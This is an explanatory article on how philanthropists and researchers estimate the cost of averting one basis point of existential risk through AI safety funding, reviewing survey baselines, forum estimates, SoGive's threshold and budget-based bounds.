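# How much existential risk a philanthropic dollar spent on AI safety averts

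## What a basis point of risk per billion dollars means

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Philanthropists fund part of it, including technical research on controlling AI systems, work on law and regulation, and fellowships that train new researchers. Some of these funders, and some researchers who advise them, express what the money buys as basis points of existential risk averted per billion dollars. With a common unit, they can compare a fellowship with a lobbying campaign, or spending on AI with spending on pandemics.

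Existential risk is the probability of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of the future's potential value. Such a loss can happen even if people survive, for example through a dictatorship that never ends or a lasting loss of human control to AI systems. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, or one in 10,000. If existential risk is 10% and a programme lowers it to 9.99%, the programme has averted one basis point.

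The 10% in that example is the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe without the spending in question. AI companies, governments and other donors will do some safety work anyway, so if that work helps, the baseline is lower than the risk with no safety work at all. A programme's impact is only the further reduction in risk that it causes.

### The two forms of the rate

Funders quote the rate either as the basis points of risk reduction that a billion dollars buys, where higher is better, or as the cost per basis point, where lower is better. Dividing $1 billion by the cost per basis point gives the number of basis points per billion. Dividing one basis point (0.0001) by its cost gives the reduction in probability per dollar.

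| Cost per basis point | Basis points per billion dollars | Reduction in probability per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| $1 billion | 1 | 10⁻¹³ |
| $100 million | 10 | 10⁻¹² |
| $10 million | 100 | 10⁻¹¹ |

Dividing a billion dollars by the cost per basis point gives the basis points averted per billion, but this does not work for an average cost. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), a review for the charity evaluator SoGive, notes that inverting the mean of an uncertain quantity does not give the mean of its inverse. If a programme has an even chance of costing $10 million or $1 billion per basis point, its mean cost is $505 million, which suggests about 2 basis points per billion. But a billion dollars spent on it averts either 100 basis points or 1, for an average of 50.5. A donor with a fixed budget who wants the largest expected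 reduction in risk should average the basis points per billion.

### Four ambiguities

Two people can quote the same figure and mean different things by it.

A claim that a programme "cuts the risk by 1%" may be relative or absolute. If the baseline risk is 10%, a relative cut of 1% lowers it to 9.9%, a reduction of 10 basis points. An absolute cut of one percentage point lowers it to 9%, a reduction of 100 basis points. Basis points are absolute by definition, so the mistake arises when someone converts a relative estimate into basis points without stating the baseline.

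The size of a risk reduction also depends on the period over which it is measured. If the risk is 0.1% in every year of a century, the risk over the whole century is about 9.5%. A programme that takes one basis point off the risk in a single year lowers the century figure by about 0.9 of a basis point, while one that does so every year lowers it by about 91. A treaty that only delays a catastrophe from 2090 to 2110 reduces the risk this century but not the total risk over all time.

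Marginal cost-effectiveness is what the next dollar achieves, while average cost-effectiveness is the total achieved divided by the number of dollars spent. If the first billion dollars in a field averts 20 basis points of risk and the second averts only 5, because donors funded the best projects first, the average cost is $80 million per basis point. But the second billion averted risk at $200 million per basis point, and the next donor should expect to pay at least that much.

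Some figures cover only extinction, while others cover every existential catastrophe. If the 10% baseline consists of 4 percentage points of extinction risk and 6 of permanent disempowerment risk, a programme that reduces both proportionally and averts 10 basis points of existential risk averts only 4 basis points of extinction risk. Its cost per basis point is therefore two and a half times higher when only extinction counts. NunoSempere uses extinction for simplicity but notes that existential risk also includes outcomes such as stable totalitarian dictatorships.

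People easily blur this distinction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns against building superintelligent AI, described the median view among surveyed AI researchers as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". The survey question covered both human extinction and similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, so some of the 10% represents outcomes in which people are still alive.

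### What a basis point is worth, what to pay for one, and what a grant achieves

Three different questions have answers in dollars per basis point, and the answers can lie far apart.

Lowering the risk of extinction by one basis point would save 800,000 lives in expectation, given that about 8 billion people are alive (8 billion multiplied by 0.0001). NunoSempere uses about $5,000 as the lowest cost at which a donor can save a life in global health. At that price, saving 800,000 lives would cost $4 billion. He also mentions valuations of $50,000 to $100,000 for a year of life. At $50,000 a year, and assuming each person has 40 years left, the same basis point is worth $1.6 trillion. Counting future generations would raise the figure.

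How much a funder should pay is a separate question that depends on its budget and the other grants available. NunoSempere compares this to buying headphones. He once estimated that a good pair brought him at least $6,000 of value in better mental health and productivity, but excellent ones cost less than $500, so $500 is the sensible limit. Similarly, a funder who can buy basis points at $100 million each should not pay $4 billion for one. Funders who reason this way set a funding bar, which is the most they will pay per basis point. The bar is a rule for deciding which grants to decline and doesn't measure what grants achieve.

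The remaining question is how much risk a particular grant averts. Suppose a $10 million grant lowers existential risk by 0.02 basis points, which works out to $500 million per basis point. If averting a basis point is worth $4 billion, the grant returns eight times its cost. It still falls short of a bar of $100 million per basis point, because the same money would avert five times as much risk elsewhere. NunoSempere suspects that confusion between these questions has inflated the valuations of longtermist projects, which aim to benefit the far future. The confusion also makes published figures hard to compare, since a basis point's worth doesn't determine whether anybody can buy one at that price.

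### How large the baseline is

Converting a relative estimate ("this work removes 1% of the problem") into basis points requires a baseline level of risk. The baseline also limits how much risk can be averted. If AI poses a 1% risk, all further AI safety work together can avert at most 100 basis points.

A widely quoted baseline comes from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to the *FAQ* on its methods. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, reports that researchers gave a mean probability of 18.3% to AI causing human extinction or similarly lasting and severe disempowerment. The median was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents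 gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. Who answers probably matters more than the wording. Only 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and the survey team thinks staff of the leading AI companies are under-represented because those companies now publish less at the conferences the team used to compile its list.

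Other groups' estimates are much higher or much lower. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts about the probability of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives median probabilities of 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 5% and 10% if it is rapid. Such a catastrophe would not necessarily be existential, so the same experts' probabilities of extinction should be lower. However, the question leaves out permanent disempowerment without mass death.

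People who have sought the subject out give estimates at the high end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% among people attending a talk at Harvard University, and attributes the gap between this and the researchers' figures partly to self-selection. Some specialists also give high estimates. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of interviews. The interviewers acknowledge that their sample is not representative.

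Time horizons add to the spread:

- Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, gives more than 10% for extinction within a decade, according to Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).
- The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports answers of 60% to 80% from three mathematics professors, low estimates from others, and a refusal from a further group to estimate at all.
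- The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. More than four in ten gave at least 10% to a catastrophe from AI this century, as Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports.

Some much-quoted probabilities concern events smaller than an existential catastrophe and cannot serve as a baseline here. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. With business as usual, they judged 18 of the 24 more than 10% likely to produce a catastrophe by 2030, but a million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as one. When the experts assumed that pragmatic mitigations would be in place, the number fell from 18 to 5, so a baseline depends heavily on what one expects others to do.

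The next table applies a relative cut of 1%, bought for $1 billion, to three baselines within the range of these answers.

| Baseline risk | Risk after a 1% relative cut | Absolute reduction | Cost per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 1 basis point | $1 billion |
| 10% | 9.9% | 10 basis points | $100 million |
| 50% | 49.5% | 50 basis points | $20 million |

Disagreement about the baseline alone can therefore change the cost per basis point by a factor of fifty. Even within the AI Impacts survey, using the mean of 18.3% instead of the median of 10% makes the same programme look almost twice as cost-effective.

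The table applies the same relative cut to every baseline, which tends to overstate the risk averted at high baselines. People who put the risk at 50% often do so because they think the technical problem is very hard, and if it is, a billion dollars of research may remove much less than 1% of the risk. Combining one person's baseline with another's relative cut can produce a figure that neither of them believes.

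The reliability of all these baselines is disputed. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% probability of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many experts with strong machine-learning skills have had little exposure to the core concepts of AI safety, so expertise in building AI systems does not guarantee a considered view of the risk. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* rejects such numbers as a guide for governments, though it accepts that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late to act on. Funders have to make grants before the experts agree, but a cost per basis point that depends on one chosen baseline is no more reliable than that baseline.

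### Why no experiment can measure it

In medicine and global health, the best evidence on an intervention's effects comes from randomised trials, which compare people who received it with people who by chance did not. NunoSempere points out that existential risk cannot be studied this way, because nobody can start several copies of the world and fund AI safety in only some of them. An existential catastrophe would also happen at most once.

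Even if we could experiment on many copies of the world, a one-basis-point reduction in risk would be hard to detect. Distinguishing a 10% risk from a 9.99% risk at the usual standards of statistical confidence would take roughly 140 million worlds with the programme and as many without it. Dividing the credit among contributors would take even more. Shapley values, a method from game theory, do this by averaging what each contributor adds across every order in which they could have joined. If researchers, donors and legislators averted a catastrophe together, calculating their shares would require knowing the outcome with each combination of them missing.

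Experiments on intermediate results are possible in principle. A fellowship could compare the careers of applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed, and a lobbying group could check whether laws pass where it campaigns. NunoSempere finds that few organisations in the field have randomised anything, and most interventions offer too few cases to learn from. Even after a good result, someone would still have to estimate how much existential risk an extra researcher or law removes, which is the hardest step.

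People who publish figures rely on four weaker kinds of evidence. Some grantmakers and researchers personally judge how much they would pay to avert a basis point of risk. Others derive a price by comparing the money available with the risk that remains, or by considering how much good the same money would do in a cause such as global health. A third group estimates how much risk AI safety work has averted so far and compares that with what the work cost. A fourth group uses simulation. They assign a range to each uncertain input, have a computer draw from those ranges many thousands of times, and read the cost per basis point off the spread of results.

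## Judgements by grantmakers and researchers

Most of the figures based on personal judgement go back to one online discussion. In November 2021 Linch Zhang, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum how many dollars they would trade off against a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Zhang asked about existential risk from every source, so the answers put a price on reducing that risk by any means, including AI safety work.

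### Zhang's question and his answer

Zhang wanted a price that would help research organisations choose what to study. He took his example from *The Precipice*, where the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at about one in a million from asteroids and one in a thousand from climate change. Removing the whole asteroid risk would avert a hundredth of a basis point, and removing the whole climate risk would avert ten. If averting a basis point is worth $100 million, removing the asteroid risk is worth $1 million and removing the climate risk is worth $1 billion. An organisation that can't think of a way to remove a risk for less than that should probably study something else.

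He defined an existential catastrophe as one that permanently leaves the value of Earth-originating intelligent life below half of what it could otherwise have reached, and he noted that this was non-standard. Extinction qualifies, and so does a future with so much suffering that its value is negative. Under this definition, a future that reaches 45% of its potential counts the same as extinction, while one that reaches 55% doesn't count at all.

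When readers asked about the period, Zhang said he meant the next 100 years, to match Ord's figures. Simon Skade, a respondent, objected that the question and the definition together seem to cover the whole future. Some respondents may therefore have considered a longer period than Zhang intended. Zhang also told respondents to assume that the money came from a funder like Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large grantmaker close to the effective altruism movement.

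His own answer, which he called "very fragile thoughts", was a graded funding bar:

- At about $100 million per basis point (10 basis points per billion dollars), he would fund the work, provided the estimate of its effect was resilient.
- At about $300 million (3.3 per billion), he leaned towards funding it if the opportunity was time-sensitive. Otherwise he wanted more research first.
- At about $1 billion (1 per billion), he leaned weakly against funding it now, but thought it deserved research and seed money.
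- Far above $10 billion (far below 0.1 per billion), he was against funding it and leaned weakly against even studying it in depth.

Zhang supported seed money at $1 billion because he thought that more donors might join the movement, and that governments or unaffiliated billionaires might pay for projects with simple, clear arguments behind them. Work that was too expensive in 2021 could then become affordable, but someone would need to have done the groundwork. At the far end of the scale, he made an exception for very large, clear plans. He wrote that a guaranteed $100 trillion plan to solve AI risk would be worth researching, though not worth the movement's funding directly. If the baseline risk from AI is 10%, that plan costs $100 billion per basis point.

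A reader asked whether Zhang would also pay $100,000 for a thousandth of a basis point, the same rate as $100 million for a whole one. He would, but he doubted that anyone could estimate such a small effect robustly, and at that scale the staff hours spent finding and checking a grant are a large part of its cost. This seriously limits the bar's usefulness. By another respondent's count, the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants mainly on risks from AI, had spent less than $6 million in its history, so every grant it had made was far too small for anyone to estimate its effect in the way Zhang required.

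### Where his figures came from

Zhang knew of at least one intervention, which he declined to name, that people in the field had gone from rejecting to supporting over a few years. As far as he knew, they had learned nothing important about it in the meantime. He inferred from this change a price that funders had evidently become willing to pay.

He then adjusted the price upwards twice. He suspected he was more optimistic than other grantmakers about how much risk the intervention averted, and if they were right, each basis point cost more than he had thought. He also expected the movement to have more money than the price implied, which would let it pay more per basis point.

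The result is a guess at how much funders will pay. When a reader asked, Zhang clarified that he meant willingness to spend at the margin, not the impact of money already spent. His private estimate for one unnamed intervention is the only part of the procedure that addresses what a grant achieves. A funder who adopts the bar is also partly copying what funders did a few years earlier.

Zhang mentioned two people who had reached similar figures. One, a friend, divided all the money available to the movement by the remaining existential risk, adjusted for diminishing returns, and arrived at slightly lower costs. The other, a grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund, gave figures in an informal conversation.

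### The other answers

The next table sets out the other answers that rest mainly on judgement. The last two come from later discussions on the same forum.

| Who gave it | Cost per basis point | Basis points per billion dollars | Stated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliver Habryka | $1 billion, probably more at the margin | 1 or fewer | Gut estimate; money is plentiful and good projects are hard to scale up |
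| Simon Skade | $154 million | 6.5 | Guesses at how far risk would rise if the movement lost money |
| Zach Stein-Perlman | $25 million if well directed, $50 million for typical spending | 40 and 20 | The sum he would be unhappy to trade for a basis point in either direction |
| Anonymous, collected by Vasco Grilo | $100 million to $10 billion | 10 to 0.1 | None known |
| A forum commenter | $100 million for the next $10 billion, possibly far above $1 billion later | 10, then possibly far below 1 | Donors fund the best projects first |
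| A commenter named Greg | $1 million, for work to slow AI down | 1,000 | Little time left, and few people doing the work |

Habryka, who made grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, thought that the movement was already funding projects that cost clearly less than $1 billion per basis point of existential risk averted. He saw very little hope of expanding them drastically at the same quality. His figure therefore applies to large additional sums, and the best small grants could cost much less per basis point.

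Skade's method was the most explicit. He supposed that the movement had $50 billion and guessed the risk of an existential catastrophe in the next century if it lost various amounts. He put the risk at 10% with all the money in hand, 10.13% after losing $2 billion, 12% after losing $20 billion, and 17% after losing everything. The first $2 billion lost adds 13 basis points of risk, or one for every $154 million. The last $30 billion lost adds 500 basis points, or one for every $60 million, which implies diminishing returns to extra funding. All of these percentages are guesses, but he laid them out so that a critic can say which step looks wrong.

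Stein-Perlman first said he would be comfortable claiming that $50 million of well-directed money could avert a basis point of existential risk, or $100 million once he allowed for less well-directed spending. He then halved both figures, because he absolutely would not take $100 million away from existing longtermist organisations in exchange for averting one basis point. He suspected that other respondents had also set their figures too high by asking only what they could comfortably defend. Zhang agreed that he would much sooner take the money from Open Philanthropy's reserves than from working organisations, and thought this probably indicated something. One possible explanation is that reserves would fund the next, weaker project, while an organisation's budget pays for work that somebody has already judged worth doing.

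The commenter in the fifth row was replying to a discussion of a price of about $1 billion per basis point. The commenter expected the next $10 billion to cut existential risk by about 1 percentage point, which is ten times as much per dollar, and the $90 billion after it to achieve far less. The commenter also expected donors to spend about $100 billion on existential risk over the next century regardless of what any one person did. If so, a donor who funds a good project today mostly frees another donor to fund something else, and the relevant marginal figure is the effect of the last dollar spent, when returns are lowest, rather than the next one.

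Another participant replied that nobody yet understood the field well enough to be confident that the last dollar would achieve so little. Even a modest chance that late spending works well keeps its expected return fairly high, so anyone defending a very low figure must be nearly sure that late spending achieves little.

Greg's figure of $1 million is the outlier. He believed that the next few years might decide the whole future and that hardly anyone was working to slow AI down, so he thought such work "could easily be as cost effective" as this figure implies. At this rate, $100 million would remove one percentage point of risk, and $1 billion would eliminate a 10% baseline risk. The figure can apply at most to the first few grants in a neglected area. It also depends heavily on how likely a campaign to slow AI down is to succeed, which he did not estimate.

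### How SoGive compiled a range

SoGive, the charity evaluator that commissioned NunoSempere's review, used these answers to develop a threshold for recommending longtermist charities. Across eight people's answers, the median price per basis point was $100 million for highly cost-effective work, $1 billion for the middling figure and $5.17 billion for the upper bound. SoGive suggested $100 million to $5.17 billion as a reasonable range and proposed £750 million, its conversion of the $1 billion median, as a tentative "Gold Standard".

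Five of the eight people on the list appear to have relied on judgement. The other three figures, from William Kiely, Ajeya Cotra and Nuño Sempere, come from calculations about the value of saving lives or the worth of the future, so they are answers to a different question.

The $5.17 billion is the midpoint between the two middle entries in a column of four, Kiely's upper figure of $340 million and Zhang's $10 billion, and nobody proposed it as a price. Zhang had said he would turn down a project if its price were far above $10 billion. The lowest entry is Stein-Perlman's $100 million, which he had already abandoned as too high.

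The individual entries hardly support SoGive's observation that the answers "clustered around $1 billion". In the middle column, only Habryka's answer and the top of Zhang's range are at $1 billion. Three people's answers are below $200 million and three are at $10 billion or more, including one in the trillions. Because the answers vary so widely, the median depends a good deal on who is in the sample. In *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, Grilo (2024) used the median of his own collection of funding bars, about 2.2 basis points per billion dollars, or $460 million per basis point. His list overlaps with SoGive's, but his median cost is less than half as high.

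SoGive said its numbers were not robust enough for the most important decisions and called for a survey of funders, charities and experts. It also suggested applying a threshold to whole categories of work, since nobody can reliably estimate the effect of a single project.

One of SoGive's readers also asked why a funder needs a fixed threshold, when it could fund the best projects first and stop when the money runs out. SoGive answered that a threshold helps a funder decide when to hold money back for better opportunities later. SoGive itself had noticed another problem. At its benchmark of £5,000 per life saved, averting a basis point of extinction risk is worth at least £4 billion, yet many respondents were willing to pay only a fraction of that. SoGive guessed that they had reduced their figures to account for uncertainty. A reader suggested instead that they were thinking about what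 current budgets could buy. That fits the answers better, because Zhang and Skade both reasoned explicitly from the amount of money available.

### Information cascades

Even closely clustered answers would have been weak evidence. In an information cascade, people give weight to what others have already said, so agreement grows without anyone learning anything new. Respondents on the forum could read one another's answers, and Stein-Perlman explicitly compared his with Zhang's. Respondents also shared many assumptions about the size of the risk and the wealth of the movement, which can produce agreement even among people who never speak to each other.

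By a standard formula, averaging *n* equally reliable estimates whose errors have a correlation of *ρ* is only as informative as averaging *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. For eight estimates with a correlation of 0.5, this gives 8 / 4.5, or about 1.8 independent estimates. Nobody knows the real correlation here, but 0.5 doesn't seem high for people who belong to the same movement, read the same books and posted in the same thread.

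In September 2022, Zhang added a note to his answer calling his range of $100 million to $1 billion "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust". He didn't think the numbers were crazy, partly because others had independently reached similar ones, and he thought people short of time could reasonably use them as a rough guide. But he worried that people would write a secondary literature and make large decisions based on them, leading to information cascades.

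Others have already reused Zhang's estimate. According to NunoSempere, Thomas Kwa worked backwards from it to price everything in effective altruism in an unpublished document. SoGive quoted Zhang's warning in full, then based a tentative standard on a median that included his figures. Someone who found similar prices in all three places might mistake them for independent estimates.

Grantmakers can pass errors to each other in the same way. NunoSempere describes funders who decline a project because they assume that another funder, who also declined it, knew something they did not. He advises against copying the Long-Term Future Fund's funding bar in particular, because its grantmakers spend only about an hour on each grant. He still accepts expert intuition "in moderation", since the field has few tools to replace it. He mentions the Delphi method as one remedy. It has a first step that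 Zhang's open thread lacked, in which participants write down their own estimates and reasons before they see anyone else's. They then revise what they wrote.

The same September 2022 note contains the only revision of the 2021 answers found in a limited search. Zhang now saw more reasons to think that averting existential risk costs more than he had said, but he gave no new figure. He also favoured caution because he thought overspending on marginal projects does more harm than underspending. The 2021 answers are best read as what a few people thought when they expected the movement to be rich.

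### What funders have said since

In September 2025, Trazzi asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* whether anyone publishes cost-effectiveness figures for AI safety charities, as GiveWell does for global health charities. He gave an invented example of such a figure, in which $10 million to some organisation would cut extinction risk from AI by 0.01% to 0.1% by 2035. That would be $1 million to $10 million per basis point, or 10 to 100 times better than Zhang's bar of $100 million. Although the example was invented, it suggests that intuitions about a plausible cost can drift a long way when nobody publishes real estimates.

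Michael Dickens, who has written about his own donations to AI safety, answered that no such service exists. He thought anyone could produce a rough estimate but would have to make up the inputs. He expected readers to disagree widely about those inputs, and thought that changing them would radically change the result. He still wanted more people to try. A staff member at Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, said that Longview does use cost-effectiveness estimates, so some private estimates exist.

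The replies to Trazzi suggest several reasons why funders keep such figures to themselves:

- Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and gave her personal view, said that estimates go out of date too quickly. A line of research can fall out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election.
- She also doubted that there were many small and mid-sized donors who would act on the numbers.
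- Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform through which donors fund mostly AI safety projects, pointed to incentives. Open Philanthropy and Longview will get their money whether or not they publish, and publishing exposes them to criticism. In a small field, it also takes a thick skin to write critically about people one knows.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind proposed publishing estimates that hold only under a stated worldview, such as a particular belief about how hard it is to make AI safe. Donors could then use the estimate that matches their own beliefs. In April 2026 Chen reported that he and Marcus Abramovitch had published a cost-effectiveness analysis of AI safety YouTubers, and that Manifund was not preparing anything similar.

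A limited search for figures from 2025 and 2026 found no funder that states a cost per basis point of existential risk averted. The closest figure is a ratio from Coefficient Giving, which writes in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* that it can typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety spending of Good Ventures, its largest funding partner. This is partly because Good Ventures is not well placed to support some areas and organisations. If that marginal spending averts a basis point for $500 million, outside donors would pay $100 million to $250 million, and if the figure is $50 million, they would pay $10 million to $25 million. The ratio is useful to a donor who has already decided to fund AI safety, but it doesn't show whether averting a basis point is cheap. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), by an individual donor,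 also relies on comparison, ranking AI misalignment as the biggest existential risk and concentrating on policy and advocacy.

AI safety funding has changed a good deal since Zhang asked his question. In the 2025 talk *How to spend 100x more on safety*, the head of Manifund estimated that AI safety spending was hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and expected billions more from people who hold shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. If good projects don't multiply as fast as the money, averting the next basis point of existential risk will cost more, as Zhang suspected in 2022.

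### Microdooms and the value of a career

Some researchers estimate how much risk a person's career averts, rather than how much a dollar averts. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, for example, uses microdooms, each a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe. A hundred microdooms make one basis point. The post predates the funders' statements above. It assumes that 350 people work in AI safety, and GPT-4 wrote most of the code for its models.

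The simplest of these models assumes that expanding the workforce from 350 to 10,000 would cut existential risk by 10 percentage points, with every recruit contributing equally. Each of the 9,650 recruits would then avert about 10 microdooms. A second model assumes that returns diminish as the field grows, and that a workforce of ideal size would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. In that model, one more career averts 49 microdooms.

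A third model assumes that the people already in the field reduce the risk by 10 percentage points in total, and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the reduction. The average worker then averts 286 microdooms, while the median worker averts 31. A grantmaker who could identify the most effective tenth in advance would get far better value than one who funds people at random.

At $100,000 a year for 20 years, a career costs $2 million. The first two models' estimates of 10 to 49 microdooms averted per career then imply a price of $4 million to $20 million per basis point, far below anything Zhang or Habryka proposed. The price is this low almost entirely because the models assume that the expanded field would reduce the risk by 10 or 20 percentage points. If the reduction were only 1 point, the simplest model would give $200 million per basis point. The author describes the models as "extremely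 naive and simple".

One commenter replied with an argument that Holden Karnofsky made in 2011 while at GiveWell. Karnofsky held that when a formula based on many guesses gives a spectacular result, one should adjust it strongly towards a sceptical starting estimate, because closer study usually shows that the result was too optimistic. The commenter thought this applied more strongly to AI safety, where researchers get much less feedback on whether their work succeeds than people in global health do. Another commenter pointed out that two people can agree on how much a project lowers the risk this decade and still differ a hundredfold on how many microdooms it averts, if one of them expects the dangerous period to last a hundred times longer.

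*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* gives a much lower figure, based on inputs its author believed were very conservative. It estimates that an additional early-career researcher is worth a few million dollars a year in donations to GiveWell's charities. If that means $3 million, saving a life costs $5,000, and only the 8 billion people now alive count, the researcher's work is equivalent to saving 600 lives a year, which is less than a tenth of a microdoom. If the researcher costs $100,000 a year, averting a basis point of existential risk costs about $130 million. The author now endorses the post only as a demonstration of what sceptical assumptions about AI imply, and so as a lower bound on the value of such careers.

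## Figures derived from budgets and from other uses of money

Some people have calculated a price for averting a basis point of existential risk without evaluating any particular grant. They start from a number that seems firmer, such as the cost of saving a life in a poor country or the total money funders hold, and work out what averting a basis point would have to cost to match it.

### The price of saving a life

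Khorton, a respondent to Zhang's question, valued the lives expected to be saved by reducing existential risk by one basis point at $5,000 each, the usual figure for global health, and got $3.5 billion for a world of 7 billion people. NunoSempere also started from the standards that funders apply to near-term causes in his 2021 answer and arrived at $70 billion or more.

Khorton's figure of $3.5 billion per basis point of existential risk averted is a break-even price. At that price, a donor who cares only about people now alive does as much good by reducing existential risk as by giving to global health.

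A chance of extinction soon complicates the comparison with global health. Greg, the commenter who wanted more work on slowing AI down, pointed out that saving a life is usually counted as adding about 40 years. If everyone dies in five years, it adds only five, so £5,000 spent on global health buys an eighth of the years usually assumed. The full reduction applies only if extinction is certain. With a 10% chance of extinction in five years, the expected gain falls from 40 years to 36.5, which hardly changes the break-even price.

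William Kiely worked backwards from an estimate of relative cost-effectiveness to a cost per basis point of existential risk averted. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had written that he expected the Long-Term Future Fund to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund. Kiely assumed that saving a life through global health costs $4,250, so saving the 800,000 lives in a basis point would cost $3.4 billion. Dividing by Todd's multiples gives $340 million per basis point if the fund is 10 times as cost-effective and $34 million if it is 100 times as cost-effective, or about 3 to 30 basis points per billion dollars.

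Kiely called this a "wrong method" because it starts from the conclusion. The calculation converts Todd's multiple for the fund's effectiveness into a cost per basis point without testing the multiple. Kiely also had to assume that the fund's grants do good only by saving people from extinction in the next 100 years, but Todd may also have counted the value of future generations. If future generations account for nine tenths of the fund's advantage, a dollar saves a tenth as many present lives as Kiely assumed, and the cost rises to between $340 million and $3.4 billion. If they account for 99.9% of it, the cost is $34 billion to $340 billion. Todd's multiple is therefore compatible with almost any cost per basis point until someone specifies whose lives it includes.

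### Open Philanthropy's last dollar

A much higher figure comes from Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst there, discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). Open Philanthropy was deciding how to divide its money between helping people alive today and improving the long-run future. A foundation that plans to spend all its money should reject any grant that does less good per dollar than the last dollar it will spend. Cotra's team wanted to know what that last dollar would buy if all the money went to the long-run future, and whether projects in that area could absorb that much.

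The team estimated that a programme costing billions of dollars would save a small fraction of the world in expectation. Dividing the cost by the fraction gave about $200 trillion per world saved. NunoSempere converts this to $20 billion per basis point, or 0.05 basis points per billion dollars.

The figure is for a programme of research to speed up responses to new pathogens, not for AI safety. The team apparently chose this research because it looked robust and could use a great deal of money. Cotra described the estimate as conservative, a lower bound on what extra money could achieve, and said Open Philanthropy thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective at the time. If she was right, averting a basis point of risk through AI safety costs less than $20 billion, but we can't tell from this figure how much less.

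At $20 billion per basis point, saving a life costs $25,000 in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. That is about five times the cost in global health, but a donor who gives substantial weight to future generations could still prefer the pathogen research. NunoSempere thinks the $200 trillion figure applies to this comparison with global development, not to deciding what to pay for a basis point out of a limited budget.

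Zhang found the figure confusing. He thought that if Open Philanthropy valued the world at $200 trillion, it should fund everything that costs up to $20 billion per basis point, but the projects it was only just declining looked far cheaper to him. Another participant answered that the effective altruism movement had perhaps $50 billion. That sum would avert 2.5 basis points at $20 billion per basis point, or 500 at $100 million per basis point.

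Confusing value with willingness to pay, which NunoSempere warns against, can greatly inflate a valuation. If averting a basis point of existential risk is valued at $20 billion, a grant that averts 0.01 basis points appears to be worth $200 million. But if other projects avert risk at a cost of $100 million per basis point, they can achieve the same reduction for $1 million.

### Bounds from the money available

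NunoSempere estimates what a funder should be willing to pay by comparing the money that people could spend with the risk that remains. He derives a strict threshold, which qualifies any project that beats it for immediate funding, and a lenient one, which rules out any project that falls short of it.

The demanding threshold assumes that it would be a good outcome if funders spent everything they had and existential risk fell to zero, so they should be willing to pay the same average rate for any single basis point of reduction. NunoSempere estimated the available funds at $3 billion to $15 billion, since Open Philanthropy had around $10 billion, would not spend all of it on existential risk, and might not be the only funder. He put the risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next 100 years. The midpoints of these ranges, $9 billion and 1,850 basis points, give about $4.9 million per basis point.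 His model, which draws values from across both ranges, gives a mean of $5.4 million and a spread of about $1.5 million to $13.2 million.

This threshold rises with the funders' wealth, even if the projects stay the same. With Skade's $50 billion and 10% risk, NunoSempere's method gives $50 million per basis point, roughly ten times his own figure. Two people who quote $50 million and $5 million may agree about every project and disagree only about how much money there is. NunoSempere accepts that the reasoning fails when funders have more than enough money to remove all the risk.

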